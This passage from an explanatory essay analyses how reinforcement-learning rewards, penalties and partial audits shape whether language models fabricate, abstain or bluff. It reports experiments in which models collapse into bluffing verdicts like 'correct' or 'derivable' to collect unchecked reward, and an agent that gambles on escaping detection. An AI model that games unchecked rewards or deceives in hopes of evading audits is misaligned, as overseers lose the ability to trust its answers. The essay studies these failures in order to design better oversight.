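Small abstention rewards are magnified in the same way. If six programs fail and two responses abstain, each abstention scores +1.73 whether the reward for abstaining is 0.1 or 10. If one program passes, six fail and one response abstains, a reward of 0.1 gives the abstention a score of only −0.11. Training therefore strongly encourages abstaining on problems the model can't solve, but only weakly discourages it on problems the model sometimes solves. If the tendency to abstain spreads to the problems it sometimes solves, the model may abstain on both kinds. Once all eight responses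 are abstentions, every score is zero and the group provides no signal to start answering again.

F no longer cancels when there is a third outcome with a different reward. The table shows the scores when a correct answer earning 1 replaces one of the six abstentions.

| Penalty F | Correct answer | Abstention | Caught fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.88 | +0.21 | −1.46 |
| 3 | +1.15 | +0.44 | −1.69 |
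| 9 | +0.78 | +0.53 | −1.73 |
| 39 | +0.63 | +0.57 | −1.73 |

Raising the penalty from 3 to 39 barely changes the score of a fabrication. It mainly makes a correct answer score hardly higher than an abstention, which is another way a large penalty can discourage answering.

The penalty can still set the threshold in groups that contain all three outcomes. An abstention scores above average when F times the number of wrong answers exceeds the number of correct ones. With three correct answers, one wrong answer and four abstentions, training favours abstaining only if F is above 3. A penalty of 3 corresponds to a 75% threshold, which matches the model's accuracy on the four questions it attempted.

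### Why rare large fines make updates noisy

Suppose a model answers the question about the missing trial eight times, inventing a summary in four responses and abstaining in the other four. The overseer catches one fabrication in ten and sets the penalty F to 39. Inventing a summary then earns an average reward of −3, so abstaining is better.

In 66% of such groups, however, the overseer catches no fabrications. Each fabrication then earns a reward of 1 and gets a normalised score of +1, while each abstention gets −1. When the overseer catches one fabrication, the abstentions score only +0.34, because the large fine also increases the standard deviation. An abstention scores −0.53 when averaged over all outcomes, so training makes fabrication more likely even though abstaining earns more reward on average.

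A larger penalty can't fix this, because the average score for abstaining stays below −0.51 however large F is. In this example, the overseer must catch about a quarter of the fabrications before any penalty can make training favour abstention. If only one response in the group is a fabrication, the overseer must catch it more than half the time. These figures are calculations for fixed groups of eight, not experimental results, but they help explain why Li and colleagues found that larger penalties did not reliably make up for too few audits.

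Leaving out the division by the standard deviation makes training favor abstaining again. In the example with four fabrications and four abstentions, the average score for abstaining becomes +1.5. But the scores vary widely between groups, with a standard deviation of 3, and vary even more if the developer raises the penalty to make up for a lower catch rate.

If the catch rate is 1%, no fabrication is caught in 96% of these groups, and their updates all favour inventing the trial. The remaining 4% must produce much larger corrections to outweigh them. If the training code limits the size of each update, it will shrink those corrections more than the ordinary updates, and training can then favour fabrication overall. Even without such a limit, a short training run may include too few catches to deter fabrication, which fits the weak effect of rare large fines in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

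## What the model must know and learn for penalties to work

Becker's offender learns about the fine, weighs it against the gain and decides. A language model in training doesn't have to do any of this. It produces an answer, a program scores the answer, and an update moves the model's weights in proportion to

A · ∇ log π(y|x)

Here A is the answer's score relative to a baseline, such as the average of its group, and ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in which to change the weights to make answer y to prompt x more likely. If A is negative, the weights move the other way and the answer becomes less likely. The formula doesn't require the model to foresee a penalty, so the model can become less likely to invent clinical trials without representing that anyone audits its answers.

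A prompt that states the penalty for a mistake, as Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests, is closer to a threat. But a model adjusts to the stated penalty only if earlier training has taught it to.

Training updates the model using only the responses it has given, so it can't reward an abstention that never occurs. Audits cover only some questions, so deterrence depends on the model also becoming more careful on the questions that aren't audited.

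### Abstention has to occur before training can reward it

Suppose a model asked about the missing trial gives one invented summary 60% of the time, other invented summaries 39% of the time, and abstains 1% of the time. A penalty halves the probability of the first summary. If the other answers all become more likely by the same factor, the other invented summaries rise to about 68% and abstention to under 2%. The model still fabricates about 98% of the time, and training has to penalise many different invented summaries before abstention becomes common.

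Bottman and Oblomkov derive a formula that shows how slowly this can start. When a model chooses between two kinds of answer, a group of n sampled answers pushes it towards one kind by an expected amount of

(n − 1) · h · (1 − h) · (difference in average reward)

where h is the current probability of that kind of answer. With the same difference in reward, the push towards abstaining is about 25 times weaker when the model abstains 1% of the time than when it abstains half the time. At 1%, only 8% of groups of eight contain any abstention at all.

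The other groups can't train the model to abstain. At most, they shift probability from the fabricated answers that the overseer caught to the ones the overseer missed.

Penalties can work even if the model rarely abstains before training. In the grade-school mathematics runs described earlier, the prompt included an instruction to write "I don't know" if unsure, and before training the model did so on 2% of held-out problems. At that rate, about 15% of groups of eight would contain an abstention. With a penalty of about 9, abstention rose to at least 99% of problems within 100 steps. An instruction in the prompt can therefore produce the first abstentions, as can written examples during supervised fine-tuning.

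The training questions matter too. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a 2025 study by Song and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning made models less likely to refuse unanswerable mathematics problems. Adding such problems to the training set, and rewarding refusal only on them, restored the refusals.

### When a bluff pays more than an honest attempt

An overseer can also reward an honest answer that takes skill. In Bottman and Oblomkov's code-judging experiment, the model received a reward of b whenever it called a Python function "correct", with no check on whether it was. It received r for calling a function "buggy" only if it supplied an input on which the function failed. Half of the functions were correct, and the other half each contained one deliberate change that broke them.

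On a broken function, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. An attempt to find the bug earns r with probability p, the model's success rate, so it earns p · r on average. In a group with four bluffs and four attempts, the expected score of a bluff is (b − p · r)/2, and that of an attempt is the same amount with the opposite sign. A different mix changes the sizes but not the signs, so training should favour honesty when

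p · r / b > 1

If a confirmed bug earns a reward of 1, looking for one earns more on average than bluffing only when the model's success rate exceeds the reward for the bluff. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the first of the two code models, found a working input in 73.5% of its attempts. At that rate, if the reward for bluffing (b) is 0.3, the reward for a confirmed bug (r) has to be above about 0.41. An invented summary that no rater can look up also earns its reward without a check, like the verdict "correct".

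Most of the runs used logic puzzles, which the researchers could generate in any number. The model had to decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules. Answering "derivable" earned a reward even without a valid proof, but answering "underivable" earned one only if the model also listed everything that does follow.

The table shows how well the formula predicted the outcome. A run counts as collapsed if the model gave the honest verdict at most 20% of the time at the end, and as surviving if it did so at least 60% of the time. In the last row, the model gets the guaranteed reward for saying "I don't know", so a collapse means that it gives that answer almost every time. "Extra training" means an earlier phase that rewarded only valid proofs and lists.

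| Task and starting model | Success rate before training | Nearest ratio at which every run collapsed | Nearest ratio at which every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two-level proofs | 77% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Logic, two-level proofs, extra training | 86% | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three-level proofs | 66% | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Logic, three-level proofs, extra training | 77% | none | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 73.5% | 0.95 | 2.00 |
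| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 70.8% | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Mathematics with abstention | 70.1% | 0.78 | 0.94 |

The formula uses only a success rate measured before training, with no constant fitted to the results. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. The ranges for code are wide, though, and most entries depend on a single run. In two rows, models also avoided collapse at ratios below 1.

The researchers used the random-reward control described earlier, which they call a lottery, to explain survival below 1. Unlike the real checker, the lottery did not give more reward when the model improved.

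At a ratio of 0.95 on the two-level puzzles, the share of honest verdicts in all four runs with the real checker first fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. All four lottery runs ended at 1% or less. The checked models' success rate had risen from 77% to about 87%, which lifted the ratio above 1 before honest attempts disappeared. Almost all of this rise came from writing better lists, and only about one percentage point came from avoiding hard puzzles. Above the threshold, the lottery runs also stayed honest, so the check changed the outcome only where the starting reward slightly favoured bluffing.

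Bottman and Oblomkov also recorded a forecast of these races before running the three-level puzzles at a ratio of 0.92. They gave each checked run a 4% to 13% chance of surviving and predicted that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three checked runs survived, though they ended at 20% to 47% honest, and all three lottery runs ended near zero. The results matched the forecast, but three runs are too few to tell whether a checked run's true chance of surviving was 5% or 30%.

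### Why the honest answer can lose ground at first

The simple ratio leaves out the functions that really are correct. On these, "correct" is the right verdict, and every update that teaches the model to give it also makes the verdict slightly more likely on broken functions. Bottman and Oblomkov account for this with an extra term, κ. A training step increases honesty only if

p · r / b > 1 + κ

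In this version, p gives more weight to functions on which the model's verdict still varies. κ starts large and shrinks as the model's verdicts on the correct functions become consistent. For both code models, the starting threshold was equivalent to a ratio of about 2.1 in the simple formula.

A run with a ratio between 1 and 2.1 should therefore get worse before it gets better. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of broken functions that Qwen2.5-Coder identified fell from 66% to zero within 30 steps and recovered to only 39% by step 100. A developer who stopped the run at step 30 would have concluded that the reward favoured bluffing.

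Raising the reward for honesty further made the same model worse at recognising correct functions. At a ratio of 3, it identified 93% of the broken functions but recognised only 45% of the correct ones, compared with 79% at a ratio of 2 and 80% before training.

A developer can reduce the early drop by starting with a high reward and lowering it later. On the three-level puzzles, models given extra training first stayed at least 67% honest under a reward at which honesty had fallen to between 4% and 15% in models without that training. These three runs all continued from the same pretrained starting point, so they don't show how reliable the method is. The result does suggest that an overseer with few checks should use more of them early, while the model is still learning to do the honest task.

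The models in these experiments had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, and no person rated their answers. The researchers left out the step in GRPO that divides by the spread of rewards. They calculate that including it would have moved the threshold for the two-level puzzles to r = b, so the formula doesn't apply unchanged to standard GRPO.

### Whether restraint carries over to unaudited questions

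An update computed on one question changes the weights that produce every other answer. To first order, it changes the log-odds of a verdict on question j by

η · Σ Pᵢ · ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩

where η is the step size, Pᵢ is the push from question i's group, and gᵢ and gⱼ are the directions in which the weights would have to move to change the verdicts on the two questions. If the directions match, correcting the model on one question also corrects it on the other. If they are at right angles, the second answer stays as it was.

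Bottman and Oblomkov measured this overlap on the two-level puzzles before reinforcement learning. Updates from derivable puzzles changed the verdict on underivable puzzles about as much as updates from other underivable puzzles did (a ratio of 1.03). Training thus acted almost as if it were adjusting one general tendency to say "derivable".

Models readily extend this kind of restraint to new questions, including ones where it is not warranted. In one run, Qwen2.5-Coder trained on broken functions alone. After 20 steps it identified every broken function in a held-out set, but by step 30 it also called every correct function buggy. In the mathematics runs with a penalty of about 9, the model refused even the held-out problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

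The held-out questions in these experiments closely resembled the training questions. Evidence of transfer across subjects is more indirect. Wang and colleagues trained policies on ordinary prompts that rarely mentioned nonexistent things, yet the policies' rate of inventing details about such things rose greatly with one reward model and fell greatly with the other. Damani and colleagues found that training on one dataset made stated confidence more accurate on six others. A direct test would audit one kind of claim and then measure fabrication in another, which neither experiment did.

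If audits check only citations, the model may learn to be careful only with citations. Similarly, a reward model can learn to favour abstention only in the field that raters check.

### Errors a model can flag and errors it can't

A penalty can teach a model to abstain selectively only if something inside the model differs between answers that are likely to be right and those likely to be wrong. When asked for a birthday that rarely appears in its training text, the model may spread its probability over many dates, and training can teach it to say "I don't know" when its probability is spread this way. But if a misconception appeared thousands of times in that text, the model may repeat it as consistently as it would a true answer.

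Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions. On 400 of them it has a recognisable sign of uncertainty and is right 20% of the time. On the other 600 it has no such sign and is right 90% of the time. If it answers everything, it makes 320 errors in the first group and 60 in the second. With a penalty of 3 and full checking, the best policy is to abstain on the first group, which reduces errors from 380 to 60 but gives up 80 correct answers.

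The model can't distinguish the remaining 60 errors from 540 correct answers. Abstaining on them is worthwhile only if the penalty is above 9, and then the model should abstain on the other 540 as well. If the overseer catches one error in ten, the two penalties become 39 and above 99. A penalty can therefore remove errors that the model could have flagged with a modest loss of correct answers, but it can remove the others only by making the model cautious about nearly everything. An audit that supplies the right answer could correct a particular misconception, but learning one person's birthday doesn't help the model answer questions about anyone else's.

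Trained models can partly separate the two groups. In the mathematics run with a penalty of about 3, the model abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and on 1% of the rest. The difference is in the right direction but small. At this penalty, abstaining scores better than answering when the chance of being right is below about 75%, and the model had solved the harder problems at most 63% of the time. Some of them had probably become easier, though, because the model's accuracy rose during training. TruthRL's models did better, and most of the answers they withheld would have been wrong.

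Feedback training can also change how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, rewarding only correct answers improved the match on the dataset used for training but worsened it on six others. Those rewards came from an answer key, so the result doesn't establish how human ratings affect calibration. Raters who prefer confident answers, however, would give the model even less reason to state doubts.

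A model's activations may also contain information that its answers don't reflect. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a probe on the two-level puzzle model before reinforcement learning and applied it, unchanged, to ten later models that had collapsed into bluffing. These models almost never answered "underivable". Their activations had shifted so that most underivable puzzles fell on the "derivable" side of the probe's original cutoff, but the probe still ranked a random derivable puzzle above a random underivable one 92% to 99% of the time.

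A better reward could therefore, in principle, discourage the models' bluffing without making them cautious everywhere. However, the puzzles contained all the information needed to solve them, whereas a model that has never encountered a fact may have no internal signal that its guess is wrong, beyond a general sign of unfamiliarity. Still, the accuracy of Prasad and colleagues' probes suggests that a large share of fabrications leave some detectable trace.

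### A learner that can't tell fluency from truth

*Epistemic Traps* describes a learner for which even accurate feedback may not be enough. As explained earlier, it assumes that the policy places a fluent false answer and a truthful one on a single scale of quality. Let p_F be the true probability that the reward model approves the false answer, p_T the same for the truthful one, and π_F the share of the time the policy gives the false answer. The policy's best estimate of how often fluency wins approval is then

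θ = π_F · p_F + (1 − π_F) · (1 − p_T)

The policy fabricates if θ is above one half. Suppose the reward model approves truthful answers 80% of the time and false ones 60% of the time. A policy that always fabricates gets 60% approval, estimates that truthful answers would be approved only 40% of the time, and keeps fabricating. A policy that is always truthful gets 80% approval and stays truthful. In this example, training leads to fabrication if the policy starts out fabricating more than 75% of the time, and to truthfulness if it starts below that.

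Truth is the only stable outcome if the reward model approves truthful answers more than half the time and false answers less than half the time. If it approves both less than half the time, the policy keeps switching between them. A learner without the single scale would settle on truth whenever the reward model approves truthful answers more often than false ones.

The overseer can therefore affect whether such a learner fabricates. Suppose audits withdraw approval from every fabrication they catch. A catch rate above one sixth would then lower the approval of false answers from 60% to below 50%, and truthful answering would become the only stable outcome. But this works only if raters approve truthful answers more than half the time. If they usually mark down "I can't find this trial", catching more fabrications can't stabilise honesty in this model. Nor can the penalty be made harsher,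 because a disapproved answer already earns zero, the lowest reward in the model.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption of a single scale, which fits the usual algorithms poorly. GRPO compares sampled answers directly rather than inferring the value of truthful answers from the approval of false ones. With approval rates of 80% for truthful answers and 60% for false ones, groups that contain both kinds therefore move the policy towards truth on average. If the policy fabricates 99% of the time, this effect is about 25 times weaker than at an even split, but it doesn't reverse. A policy could still get stuck because it rarely samples an honest answer, but that is an exploration problem rather than a mistaken estimate of what honesty is worth. The single scale may better describe a reward model that was trained on few honest admissions and learned to score fluency instead.

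Experiments testing the paper's predictions used six models, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Each model repeatedly chose between agreeing with a user's factual error and correcting it. A program approved each of the two choices at a set rate, and the prompt listed the model's ten most recent choices and their results. Agreement was rare when the program usually approved corrections and rejected agreement. When it usually approved both, runs differed widely, and when it usually rejected both, the models often switched between them.

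These results match the predicted pattern, but the researchers never updated the models' weights, so they tested how models respond to a short history rather than what RLHF teaches. The task was also about agreeing with users, and the researchers did not test hallucination separately. Frequent switching when both choices usually fail is only weak evidence that a learner uses a single scale, because a learner without such a scale might also keep trying the alternative.

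A second model in *Epistemic Traps* covers an agent that deliberately gambles on escaping detection, which is much closer to Becker's offender. The agent can't believe that the chance of being caught lies outside a certain range, whatever the evidence. The gamble stops looking worthwhile when the believed chance exceeds

(V_S − V_H) / (V_S − V_F)

where V_S is the value of an undetected deception, V_H that of honesty and V_F that of being caught. In the experiment these were 100, 10 and −100, which gives 45%. An agent unable to believe in a chance above 10% would keep gambling even if the overseer caught it every time.

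The paper concludes that an agent's beliefs matter more than the size of the penalty. But size still matters, because a larger penalty lowers the threshold in the paper's own formula. If V_F were below −800, the threshold would drop under 10%, and deception would no longer be a stable outcome even for this agent. In the accompanying test, the researchers used system prompts to make models overconfident or pessimistic about detection. The overconfident models almost always gambled, but this mainly shows that models follow such prompts. It doesn't establish that training produces beliefs that evidence can't change.

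### Whether fabrication is mathematically unavoidable

In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, Karpowicz (2025) makes the stronger claim that no training could succeed. The paper treats a model's internal components as bidders in an auction, each with partial knowledge that could shape the answer. An ideal answer would meet four conditions: the components report their knowledge truthfully, the answer expresses no more confidence than they supplied, every relevant component contributes, and the result is the best answer the available knowledge allows.

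Karpowicz proves that no way of combining the components can meet all four conditions when a question makes the components compete over a fact they share. The proof uses an economics theorem by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont, which determines the payments that make truthful reporting each bidder's best choice. Those payments can't in general add up to zero. In the auction model, a sum of zero stands for creating no extra confidence.

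The result doesn't imply that a model has to state falsehoods. One of Karpowicz's examples is a question about the outcome of trade talks between two countries. The model knows that the talks took place and what one side wanted, but not how they ended. It could invent a tariff agreement, or it could report what it knows and say that it doesn't know the outcome. Karpowicz describes the second answer as truthful and says it uses the available knowledge. That answer meets the goal of preventing fabrication, although Karpowicz adds that users may find it irritating and unsatisfying.

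Karpowicz also states that the theorem doesn't show that every model or every query must fail, and that an answer with excess confidence can still be true. In the version of the argument for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, the measured excess is positive however one divides the model into components. Because the excess is positive for both true and false answers, it can't be used to identify the fabricated ones.

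The simplest reply to claims that hallucination is unavoidable is that a model that always abstains never fabricates. In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura (2026) accepts this and asks how many questions a model could answer without ever being wrong. Imamura counts only an incorrect "yes" or "no" as a hallucination.

In a formal theory of arithmetic that is free of contradictions, some statements are provable, some are refutable, and others are neither. No program can always reply "yes", "no" or "I don't know" while saying "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one. If one could, the statements to which it said "yes" would form a computable set containing everything provable and nothing refutable, and logicians proved decades ago that no such set exists. A program that always gives one of these replies and is never wrong must therefore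 say "I don't know" to some statements that the theory proves or refutes.

The limit applies to certain infinite families of questions. Imamura notes that it doesn't apply to simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition alone, where a program can in principle answer everything correctly. It doesn't apply to a finite registry of clinical trials either, because a program could look up each entry. The obstacles there are missing knowledge and the effort of checking.

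The reply therefore refutes the claim that every model must fabricate, but a policy that abstains when it should is useful only if training can find it. Imamura gives one reason it may not, citing experiments by Nirman and colleagues in which many users preferred confident or unmarked falsehoods to an explicit admission of ignorance. If raters share that preference and don't check the facts, their feedback will move the model away from such a policy, even though it is mathematically possible.
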